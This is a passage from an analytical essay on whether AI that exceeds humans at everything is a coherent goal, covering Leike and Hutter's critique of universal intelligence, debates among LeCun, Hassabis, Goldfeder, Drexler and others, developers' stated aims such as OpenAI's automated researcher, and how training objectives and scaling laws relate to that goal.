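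But an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity, so a translator of only 20 bits could change that weight by a factor of about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015) examined how severe this problem can get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Marcus Hutter also co-wrote the original definition. For example, an environment might offer two first moves, one leading to the maximum reward forever and the other to no reward forever. The weights can be chosen so that this environment gets 99.9% of the total. Every agent that makes the right first move then scores above 0.999, and every agent that doesn't scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

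A similar trick can give almost any behaviour a high score. To make an agent that does nothing score well, Leike and Hutter give most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing and cuts off all reward forever if it acts. Under those weights, doing nothing scores as close to the maximum as we like. They prove the same for every policy that a computer can carry out. They also show that AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on one reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another. They conclude that intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is "entirely subjective".

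One could object that these machines are rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. As with vague words, we could consider only the reasonable choices, but nobody has a good account of which machines are reasonable. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find natural machines by looking at how easily each can simulate the others, but his method turned out to have no solution. We could instead require a short translator to and from some machine that we trust, but then we would have to justify trusting that one, which is the same problem we had with Model X and Model Y. Some rankings, such as the crude learner above Deep Blue, may well hold on every machine that anyone would defend, but this is an unproven guess.

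Bennett thinks it is a mistake to measure software by itself. A program's success also depends on the hardware that runs it and the world it acts in, and changing either can make the same program fail. He therefore defines intelligence for the whole system, including its body.

Leike and Hutter's second result bears even more directly on "better at everything". They prove that when the list contains all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it by doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is because, if two agents ever behave differently, some environment leads up to the point where they differ, then rewards one choice forever and the other never. So no person or possible machine dominates even an agent that does nothing.

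System B dominated the human on a list of three attributes, but on the longest possible list, no system dominates any other. If "everything" means every computable environment, no system can exceed humans, or even a stone, at everything.

### The relativity of AGI

In *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026), Majumdar argues that calling a system an AGI makes no sense without saying which tasks it will face. He defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, the ability to adapt within a task, learning that carries over to new tasks, and robustness to small changes. Each condition is relative to a set of tasks, a task distribution (how often each task comes up), a way of scoring the tasks, and a budget of time and computing power.

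Majumdar's main theorem is that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. To prove it, he takes a task that the system does well and a task that it does badly. He puts all the weight on the good task, then all of it on the bad one, and sets the pass marks between the two scores. This shows rather little. He wrote the distribution into the definition, so changing the distribution can naturally change the verdict, and a distribution with one task in it is hardly a test of generality.

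The theorem about fragility is more interesting. Suppose we require a system to succeed on 95% of tasks, and it always fails one task, such as untangling Christmas lights. This task almost never comes up under the original distribution. If we shift 6% of the distribution's weight to this task, the system fails at least 6% of the time and no longer qualifies. Majumdar describes such shifts as "arbitrarily small" in his abstract, but his theorem requires a shift larger than the failure rate we tolerate. A system that starts with almost no failures would still qualify under the 95% requirement after a 1% shift.

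He also proves that a system's lowest average score, across all possible distributions over a finite set of tasks, equals its score on its worst task. He takes this to show that no system can be an AGI independently of the distribution. But by the same equation, a system that passes the bar on its worst task passes under every distribution. Likewise, a machine that beats humans on each task in the set beats them on average however often each task comes up, just as system B beat the human on every weighting. So someone who claims that a machine is better than humans must either say how common the tasks are or show that it wins on all of them. Either way they have to name the set of tasks, and Majumdar is right that people who talk about AGI usually don't.

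(Majumdar argues further that no computer program could decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. A result about all agents at once wouldn't stop us from finding out a good deal about one agent by testing it.)

### Are humans general?

Everyone agrees that humans can't do everything. Yann LeCun has denied for several years that general intelligence exists, and he did so again on a podcast in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. He said that we feel general, but "it's simply an illusion". His example was chess, which we play badly because we don't have the memory to search through a large tree of possible moves.

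Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem means, in practice, that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it has to learn. By generality he meant that a system's architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and the large AI models that companies now build have this property, at least approximately. He also found it amazing that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

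LeCun then made a longer case with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, as being able to adapt to any computable task given enough resources. They argue that humans have neither. Even if a brain could in principle learn anything with unlimited memory and time, real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They say we don't notice the rest because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

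Hassabis's version of generality is very weak. He compares brains to Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. A 1980s home computer with enough memory could also run any program, but nobody would call it intelligent. He also requires the ability to learn a program, which is a much stronger requirement, but the comparison with Turing machines gives no reason to think that brains meet it. His remark about inventing chess is better evidence. People have learned to do calculus, fly aeroplanes and read X-rays, none of which evolution prepared them for.

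Goldfeder and colleagues accept that humans can learn a remarkable range of things, but they object to calling that range general because it is tiny compared with the space of all possible problems. By that standard nothing finite could be general, and the word would be useless for comparing minds. In ordinary use, a general store is general because it sells more kinds of goods than a shoe shop, even though it doesn't stock everything.

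### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues propose that a useful definition of the field's goal must pass three tests:

1. It must be feasible, so that the goal is possible at least in theory.
2. It must be internally consistent, so that a definition that claims generality describes something that really is general.
3. It must be assessable, with clear subgoals and a clear way to measure progress.

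They then argue that each of the well-known definitions fails at least one.

They say Legg and Hutter's definition fails on feasibility, because nothing with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. They base this partly on the no-free-lunch theorem and partly on an argument about energy: if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing. This assumes that every task needs its own share. But someone who learns to read can use that skill for recipes, contracts and love letters, and a system that learns tasks as they arise needn't use energy on the ones that never do. They say a definition by Morris and her Google DeepMind colleagues also fails, though it requires only a wide range of tasks. The energy argument doesn't apply to that definition, because a wide range is not infinite.

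Most of the others fail on consistency, including the standard of a well-educated adult in *A Definition of AGI* and a remark by Hassabis about doing almost any cognitive task that humans can do. The objection to each is that human abilities aren't truly general, so a goal defined by them can't be either. This is mainly an objection to the word "general". If Hassabis renamed his goal "artificial human-range intelligence", it would pass, and his company wouldn't have to change its work. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that semantics matter when defining the goal of an entire field. They worry, reasonably, that people who mistake human abilities for complete generality will build imitations of humans and ignore useful things that we can't do.

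OpenAI's charter definition, which is based on economically valuable work, can't be assessed because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. This criticism doesn't depend on what "general" means, and it applies equally to general superhuman AI.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of AGI. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. It doesn't need to be good at everything at the start, and is measured by how quickly it learns new skills. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry, and they argue that specialised systems outperform general ones in practice.

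The new target has to pass the same three tests. It is more feasible than Legg and Hutter's because it leaves out most computable environments and lets a system learn one job, forget it and learn the next. How many tasks remain outside the human range depends on the word "utility", which the four admit they haven't defined. They mention economic value and agreement across society as candidates, but leave the choice to others because, they say, it makes little difference to their argument. The choice does affect the target, since the list of tasks is fairly short if utility means what customers will pay for now, but could be almost as long as the one they call infeasible if it means whatever might benefit anyone someday.

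It is less clear that Goldfeder and colleagues are consistent. They criticise goals based on the human range, but the first half of their own definition covers "any task humans can do", which includes both laundry and working out how proteins fold. They can reply that one adaptable learner produces many specialists, but a learner that could become better than us at any human task is very close to what Hassabis calls general. The version in the paper's abstract is narrower, covering only "anything important" that humans can do, but then somebody has to decide what is important.

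Goldfeder and colleagues are most confident about assessability, because speed is easy to measure. That is true for one skill, but comparing systems across several skills brings back the weighting problem. If one system learns chess in an hour and bookkeeping in 100 hours, while another learns each in 20, which is the faster learner depends on how much we care about bookkeeping. We also have to decide how good a system must be before it has learned a skill, and which skills to sample from a range that Goldfeder and colleagues call effectively unbounded. The definition also sets no time limit, so a system that needed 1,000 years to beat us at bookkeeping would still qualify. Legg and Hutter noted long before that succeeding in the very long run may take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually work.

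By its own standards, superhuman adaptable intelligence does better than Legg and Hutter's measure on feasibility, but it doesn't clearly do better than ordinary definitions of AGI on the other two tests. It has a metric for a single task but no agreed way to use it to judge whether the whole target has been met.

Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to one Chollet proposed in 2019. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a scope of tasks, allowing for priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system knew at the start, experience is how much practice it had, and generalisation difficulty is how different the new situations are from those it practised on. If Priya and Sam both become decent tennis players after 50 hours of practice, but Priya had already played badminton for ten years, Sam did better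 on Chollet's measure because he knew less at the start.

That correction matters for AI systems, which may have seen thousands of similar problems during training. A system that seems to learn a new skill in seconds may have known most of it already, and its speed alone doesn't show whether it did. Chollet's definition also refers explicitly to a scope of tasks, so anyone who uses it has to state the scope. He recommends measuring progress against human intelligence, which he describes as general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the recommendation and call the description a contradiction. Bennett objects that Chollet's formal version relies on Kolmogorov complexity and is therefore as subjective as Legg and Hutter's.

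### How much generality the aim needs

General superhuman AI, as most people define it, has to beat humans at what humans do. None of these theorems rules that out.

Suppose Nora lives somewhere with persistent weather and predicts that each day's weather will match the last, but one day in ten she is distracted and predicts the opposite. A machine that applies her rule without lapses will beat her there. It would lose to her in a place where the weather changed exactly on the days she was distracted. The no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that such a place is logically possible, but nobody lives in one. Where weather is pure chance, neither Nora nor the machine can expect to be right more than half the time. Yudkowsky's clause about optimal performance covers that case, as it does tic-tac-toe.

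The argument from finite resources is no more of an obstacle. Human brains are finite too, and between them they cover everything on the human list. If one finite brain can learn surgery and another can learn contract law, then a finite machine, or several copies of one, can in principle learn both. Such a machine might be too expensive or beyond what engineers know how to build, but no theorem about infinitely many problems can show that.

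Complete generality might even be a disadvantage. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, the theoretical agent supposed to be perfect across all computable environments. It would start out knowing nothing about roads. An ordinary self-driving system can do almost nothing else, but its designers have built in a great deal of knowledge about our planet.

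A fixed list of present-day jobs would be too narrow, however. Nobody in 1900 could write software, but people learned to within a few years of the first programmable computers. If a machine beat us at every existing task but couldn't learn new ones, we would soon be better than it at something. So the aim requires the ability to learn whatever humans could learn in a working lifetime, which covers far more tasks than anyone could list today but far fewer than all computable tasks.

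The boundary of this range is unclear, and mathematics can't settle it. Some environments in Leike and Hutter's proof reward one agent simply for being itself, and these have counterparts in ordinary life. A wedding guest may prefer the groom's brother's speech to any speech by a machine because the brother gave it. As with Maria's song, we would have to decide whether giving that speech counts as a cognitive task.

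## Is anyone trying to build AI that exceeds people at everything?

Step 3 of the objection is that, even if a machine could beat people at everything they can learn, developers are working on more specific things. The usual reasons given are that buyers pay for particular tasks, many human abilities have no buyers, and every extra ability costs money.

### The case against breadth

The economist Robin Hanson (1997) made an early version of this argument in *Is Software Generality Overrated?*, an internet post written a few days after Deep Blue's victory at chess. He noted that a focused program had reached the milestone, and that its makers had used fairly standard software engineering. He had no doubt that software would one day be at least as broad as people, but he wondered how long the costs of breadth would delay it.

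Hanson observed that people already have more generality than they can use, so adding more may bring little benefit. Someone who could learn many different things may spend all day on one narrow task and wish to do something else. A program that does many things also runs more slowly and takes longer to write, test and maintain. People rely on an enormous amount of common sense, and writing it all down for computers looked daunting. He thought people might therefore keep the most general reasoning and leave the routine parts to computers. Computers would get faster, but people would also get better at general tasks, partly by learning to use computers. If we then found ways to speed up our own brains soon enough, AI might never displace us at the most general work.

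K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, applies similar reasoning to far more capable AI. He argues that we value AI systems for the services they provide, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. A system that designs spacecraft, for example, doesn't have to write symphonies. He also sees little benefit in merging the daily work of fields such as organic chemistry and financial management, because each has its own body of knowledge. Customers will keep wanting new services, but a separate service can develop them. He concludes that there is no compelling practical reason to build one agent that does everything and improves itself.

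Drexler still expects something close to general superhuman AI, because he thinks the collection of services will become comprehensive. He remarks that the "C" in "comprehensive AI services", his name for the collection, is effectively the "G" in AGI. He pictures the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. When a customer brings a task that falls in a gap between tiles, the development service creates a new service to cover it.

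Such a collection raises the same question as a language model with a chess engine and a calculator: does it count as one AI system? Customers might not notice whether they were using one system or many, since Drexler includes a service that coordinates the others and presents them through a single interface.

Drexler argues that nobody needs to put every ability into one agent. But he also thinks that people will probably build such an agent anyway unless somebody prevents them, because so many people want to.

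### Do specialists beat generalists?

Goldfeder and colleagues add that breadth makes a system worse at each thing it does. In biology, they write, a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one. In machine learning, the corresponding problem is negative transfer, in which training a system on one task harms its performance on another.

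Training a neural network means adjusting the numbers inside it to reduce its errors, and two tasks can require opposite adjustments to the same number. A couple sharing a thermostat have a similar problem if he prefers 18 degrees and she prefers 22. If we measure each person's discomfort by the square of the distance from their preferred temperature, their total discomfort at temperature *t* is (*t* − 18)² + (*t* − 22)². This is lowest at 20 degrees, where each has a discomfort of 4, although either would have none living alone. The conflict would disappear if they had a second thermostat in another room, or if they both preferred 20 degrees.

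Drexler describes an engineering equivalent of the second thermostat, a translation system in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. Nobody assigned the small networks specialities, but during training they came to handle different aspects of the text. Goldfeder and colleagues see this kind of design as an acknowledgement that one uniform network can't do everything well. They may be right, but a company can still train the whole system together and sell it as one product. A defender of general AI can accept that a general system might have specialised parts, as a hospital does.

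The main example from Goldfeder and colleagues is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Its designers chose the architecture and training for that one task, and the results were far better than before. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that also had to fold laundry would not match a specialist at proteins unless it developed the same specialisation internally.

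AlphaFold shows that specialising can work very well, but not that a generalist would have done worse, because Goldfeder and colleagues report no results for a generalist on the same task. Their exception for internal specialisation also makes the claim hard to refute. If a generalist matched AlphaFold, they could say that it must have specialised internally.

Researchers could directly compare a specialist with a generalist in two ways. They could give both systems the same total computing power, so that the specialist spends all of it on proteins and the generalist perhaps a hundredth. The specialist would probably win, but this would mostly show that practice helps. Or they could give both systems the same amount of training on proteins and train the generalist on other things too. If the generalist did worse, that would be negative transfer. If it did better, the other training would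 have helped, which Goldfeder and colleagues accept can happen when tasks share an underlying structure. Researchers would need to measure how often each happens across the tasks that people do, because one successful specialist isn't enough evidence.

Goldfeder and colleagues also consider the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that improve with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on expert knowledge. They agree with it but say it doesn't undermine their argument. They argue that as computers get more powerful, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that folds them, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't establish how large the benefit is, and a buyer with forty tasks might happily give up a small benefit to use one system for all of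 them.

Even if specialised machines always beat general ones, general superhuman AI only has to beat people. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays chess much better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever. A general system could lose every game to that program and still beat Carlsen. So the advantage of specialised machines supports step 3 only if it is large enough that nobody would pay for a general one.

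### One model or a thousand?

Critics of Drexler's model have said that developing so many separate systems could be expensive, as he acknowledges. If a company wanted to offer 1,000 services and developed a separate model for each at $2 million, the total would be $2 billion. If it instead spent $500 million on one broad model and $100,000 adapting it to each service, the total would be $600 million. I made these figures up, but in general separate models are cheaper for a few services, and a broad model is cheaper beyond some number (here, 263).

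Hanson's point about speed favours narrow models. A broad model is often larger than a single task requires, so each answer costs more to produce. If an answer costs 1 cent from the broad model and 0.1 cents from a narrow one, the narrow model saves 0.9 cents per answer. A company that already has the broad model spends an extra $1.9 million to develop a narrow one, and recovers that money after about 211 million answers. A popular translation service might justify that expense, but a tool for reading parish registers from the 1700s would not.

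We should therefore expect companies to sell broad models for most things and narrow ones for a few very common tasks. In 2019, Drexler called generality "a challenge, not a default". At the time, developers still used separate networks to recognise faces and to classify other images. Now a single language model can translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions, and developers often adapt a broad model to a particular use.

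This also changes the rest of Hanson's calculation. If a model can pick up much of common sense from text, nobody has to write it down by hand. General ability that goes unused is wasteful in a person mainly because a person can only be in one place, so a nurse who would have made a good architect doesn't design buildings. But copies of one model can work in a hospital and an architect's office at the same time, so the company that sells it gets paid for both abilities.

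Some buyers also can't say in advance which abilities they need. Drexler mentions the danger that people will build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. Someone who wanted such an agent would pay for a wide range of abilities, because the best opportunity next year might be in shipping, insurance or pop music.

The economic reply supports breadth only up to a point. A profit-maximising company will add an ability when it expects the ability to bring in more than it costs. It may want its model to be good at bookkeeping and at comforting a bereaved customer, but it is unlikely to pay for a model that beats every ten-year-old at inventing playground games. Unless training produces abilities like this by accident, the profit motive leads to AI that exceeds people at most of the things people pay for, which is much less than everything. OpenAI's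 charter sets roughly this aim.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI has described its aim differently in its charter, on its vision page and in the principles Altman published in 2026. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described those principles as focusing less on AGI than the charter did, and more on power and the present. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then listed three main goals for the company: to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy, and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They also wrote that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

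Google DeepMind also has aims that differ in ambition. Its 2025 post on AGI sets a lower bar than the technical paper it introduced. Hassabis, as quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". But he also co-wrote the AlphaFold paper. His company evidently works on specialized and general AI at the same time, so its work on one doesn't show that it is insincere about the other.

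| Scope | Aim | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| All or most cognitive tasks | AI that is "generally smarter than humans" | OpenAI's vision page |
| All or most cognitive tasks | Doing almost any cognitive task that humans can do | Hassabis, quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues |
| Economically valuable work | Outperforming humans at most of it | OpenAI's charter |
| AI research | An automated AI researcher | Altman and Pachocki |
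| One chosen domain | Predicting the structure of proteins | Google DeepMind's AlphaFold |

The first two aims in the table come close to general superhuman AI, although Hassabis describes AI that only matches humans. Statements like these are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what developers spend money on. But anyone who claims that developers aim for less has to rely mainly on the same statements, which don't support that claim very well.

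The heads of several companies have recently distanced themselves from the word "AGI". Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collected examples. In August 2025 Altman called it "not a super useful term". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he had always disliked it, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, called it outdated. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, doubted that anyone would soon achieve AGI as defined in the company's contract with OpenAI.

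Gizmodo thinks that the companies are backing away because large language models can't deliver AGI. It also mentions a more flattering explanation, that researchers now have loftier goals and find AGI too limiting. If the first explanation is right, the companies' real aims have shrunk, and if the second is right, they have grown. Since a dislike of the word fits both, we can't infer much from it about what anyone is trying to build. (One company, Safe Superintelligence, has put the loftier goal in its name, but a name doesn't come with a list of abilities.)

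AI researchers' goals have also changed before. In late 2017 Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Axios' *AI researchers are halting work on human-like machines* that researchers had "pretty much stopped trying to mirror human thinking" and were concentrating on engineering with what they had already invented. OpenAI published its charter a few months later. Moore may have been right about most researchers, even if a few well-funded ones were doing something else.

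### The automated AI researcher

OpenAI's most specific aim covers a single occupation, AI research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company says it hopes to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would work under human supervision on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI had earlier aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and by its own measurements it has reached that goal. The intern carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

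The intern is a far better specified target than AI that is smarter than humans, because it has an occupation, an approximate task length and a date. But the definition leaves out how often the system must succeed and how much help it may have. OpenAI reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some managers might say that an intern who needs this much help hasn't really done the task, while others would expect an intern to need it.

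The goal for 2028 is vaguer. Altman and Pachocki say that by then AI systems may be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, but they give no figure. OpenAI uses a scheme by the research organisation Epoch AI that divides research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing and communicating. The company's researchers used AI agents more for every type of work in August 2026 than in January. But high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents produced, and people still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to release a system. An AI that did everything except the deciding might or might not count as an automated researcher, depending on how much weight we give to deciding. Even a target that covers only one job therefore has a small version of the weighting problem.

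A company that chooses a partial target may still be pursuing the general one. Good argued in 1965 that a machine needs to surpass us only at designing machines, and that progress in everything else would follow. A company that believed him might work on AI research first because it wanted everything else. A company that only wanted to sell better programming tools might build much the same system. Once the automated researcher existed, the first company would set it to work on whatever abilities were still missing, while the second would stop when its tools were selling well.

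OpenAI's reasons don't show which kind of company it is. OpenAI says automated research could lower the cost of advanced intelligence and help solve alignment. It adds that these benefits don't necessarily justify rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that it doesn't yet know how to take this process all the way safely.

### Abilities that nobody has asked for

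None of these aims includes telling jokes or playing office politics, both of which were on Minsky's list in 1970. They also leave out a sense of smell, memories of one's own childhood, and boredom. Nobody is advertising an AI model that gets bored with one job and takes up another, though boredom can be useful. Hanson wrote that people like him leave promising careers because they are bored and want to try something new, which is one way people come to know about more than one subject.

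An aim can include abilities that its statement doesn't mention. "Any cognitive task" presumably includes telling jokes, even though Hassabis didn't say so. An aim limited to economically valuable work includes telling jokes only because audiences pay for it. Remembering your own childhood is harder to include. Almost nobody pays for it, and as with Maria's song, it may not make sense to say that a machine could do it better than you.

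Altman and Pachocki also want to leave some things to people. They say people will set direction, make trade-offs, and bring values, taste, care and responsibility to the work, and that their long-term role will include deciding what is worth doing. However, an AI system could have better judgement than we do and still leave the decisions to us, just as a driving instructor lets her pupil drive even though she drives better. Altman and Pachocki don't say whether they want a system that lacks the abilities this role requires or one that has them and defers to people.

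So step 3 is probably right if "everything" means every human attribute. No developer has published a list of those attributes, and no customer would pay for all of them. Step 3 is much weaker under the usual definition of general superhuman AI, which only requires AI to exceed people in virtually all cognitive abilities. Some developers say they want something close to that, and building a profitable broad model would take them a long way towards it even if they didn't mean it.

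### Should AGI be the goal?

Another group of critics assumes that people aim at AGI and wants them to stop. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes all of them worse. They think the aim affects research enough that giving it up would make a large difference, partly because researchers could spread their computing power more evenly over other goals.

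The trap closest to step 2 is the "illusion of consensus". When everyone uses the same term, people assume they agree about the goal and never discuss what it should be. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to contested terms in themselves. They cite the view that disagreement about privacy, which also has no agreed definition, is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new circumstances. They think disagreements about AGI often reflect conflicting values, so researchers should bring them into the open. They similarly complain that "universal intelligence" of the kind that Legg and Hutter defined presents a choice of values as if it were purely technical.

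The "goal lottery" is a trap in which researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite as examples OpenAI's emphasis on economic value and the pursuit of top scores on popular benchmarks, which brings money and prestige even when the scores are weak evidence of how well a system works in real uses. They also point to the history of deep learning, the method behind today's large models. Researchers neglected it for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, and it revived in the 2010s partly because suitable hardware had become available.

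The history of deep learning is a good reason to support several approaches at once, but not a good one to oppose AGI in particular. General AI was the unfashionable goal when Moore said that researchers had stopped trying to imitate human thinking, so by the same reasoning people should have kept supporting it.

"Generality debt" is the most original of the traps. It means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what the tool is for. The term is a play on "technical debt", the extra work that programmers create for themselves by taking shortcuts. For example, a town council might build a "multi-purpose hall" because the councillors can't agree whether they want badminton or concerts, then find that the ceiling is too low for badminton and the echo ruins the concerts.

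Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers mean by generality, including handling many tasks, being trainable for any task, coping with unfamiliar data and pursuing many goals. A system could have some of these without the others. They also cite the complaint that engineers can't test a system under its standard operating conditions if its makers advertise it for every condition. This seems to me a stronger objection than the one about consensus, because even if everybody agreed on what "general" means, a developer who specified only that would still not have decided what to test.

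The obvious response is to keep the goal and improve the definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat the AGI levels scheme by Morris and colleagues as a serious attempt to do this. The scheme separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, and it resembles the standard levels of driving automation, which could help people say openly which risks a standard is meant to address. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps.

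They still prefer to drop the goal, partly because AGI conflicts with their recommendation that the field pursue many specific goals. People often want AGI as a goal because it would give the whole field a single vision. But a precisely defined AGI would be a specific goal, so it could conflict only with having many goals, and whether it does depends on how much of the field's money it takes. A laboratory that spends a tenth of its budget on AGI and the rest on medicine and weather forecasting still has many goals.

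Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that the term "AGI" encourages hype however well anyone defines it, because "intelligence" and "generality" sound useful for almost everything. People can then attach their own hopes and fears to AGI and use them to ask for more power and resources. This is plausible, but it is an objection to the word rather than the target. Companies could pursue the same target under a duller name without the hype, though switching to "superintelligence" would hardly reduce it.

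Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that researchers who insist on an overarching goal should aim to support and benefit people. This goal is at least as vague as AGI, because people disagree about what a complete list of benefits would include and how to weigh a cheaper medicine for one group against better schools for another. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that researchers have established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of particular people, such as patients or consumers, and that democratic procedures can settle some disagreements about what counts as a benefit.

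A company could also adopt their goal without changing its plans. OpenAI's mission is already to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so it could say that benefiting people is the goal and AGI is the means. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would presumably then ask for evidence that AGI achieves that goal. If patients need their scans read sooner, for example, OpenAI would have to show that a general system helps them more than a cheaper program that only reads scans.

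## Can developers reach a goal that they cannot measure?

Machine learning adjusts a system a little at a time, in whatever direction improves a score. Nobody has a score for being better than people at everything, so it seems that nobody can train a system to reach that goal, however much they want to.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a version of this argument. They say measuring progress precisely is one of the strongest causes of progress, and that an unmeasurable definition is "not really much of a definition at all". The second remark goes too far, because a definition can be precise even if nobody can measure what it defines. But a developer can't train a system on a fact that nobody can find out.

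In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily we can check the results. Checking is easiest when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's real quality, and we can rank solutions from better to worse. A Sudoku solution, for example, is easy to check. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it was good for people. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to check, and to become much better at those tasks than at others.

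Wei's evidence is that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks. But he also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. We would therefore see much the same record even if AI had improved just as fast at tasks that are hard to check. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing materials beforehand, such as an answer key for a maths problem or tests for a program.

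### What developers score in practice

Developers usually train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a vast amount of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose it has to predict the last word of "The nurse checked the patient's pulse" from the words before it. If it gives "pulse" a probability of 20%, its error on that word is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to make "pulse" more likely, and at 40% the error would be about 0.9. The model's score, called the loss, is the average of these errors over all the text, with no separate score for medical knowledge.

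The second stage usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earn high rewards. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a fairly typical set of rewards. If a maths problem has one correct answer, a program compares the model's answer with it. If the task is to write code, the developers run tests on the code. If many different answers could be good, they train a second network, called a reward model, to score them.

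When a program can check a model's answers, nobody has to read them to assign rewards. *RLPR* (2025) observes that this limits the method to subjects with reliable checkers. It tries to get around the limit by rewarding the model according to the probability it gives to a known correct answer. This doesn't need a checker, but somebody still has to supply the correct answer.

The objection is right that no developer trains directly on general superhuman ability. Developers train on prediction error, checked answers and scores from reward models, and hope that this training also produces the abilities they want.

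### From prediction error to performance

Prediction error falls in a regular way as models get bigger and read more. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described it with a formula known as a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The symbols have these meanings:

- L is the model's loss, its average prediction error.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
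- D is the number of tokens in its training text.
- E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will say next.
- A/N^α is the extra error from having a model of limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra error from having limited text and training.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. With these values, halving the error due to limited model size requires a model about 7.7 times as large, and halving the error due to limited text requires about 12 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, used the same computing power but had four times as many parameters and about a quarter as much text. The formula puts Chinchilla's error about 0.25 above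 the minimum and Gopher's about 0.29, so it correctly predicts that Chinchilla does better. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the predicted runs got larger relative to the runs used to fit it.

Customers, however, care about whether a model can do a task, rather than its prediction error. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed results on 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%) as prediction error fell. On the others, performance was noisy, got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly or showed no trend.

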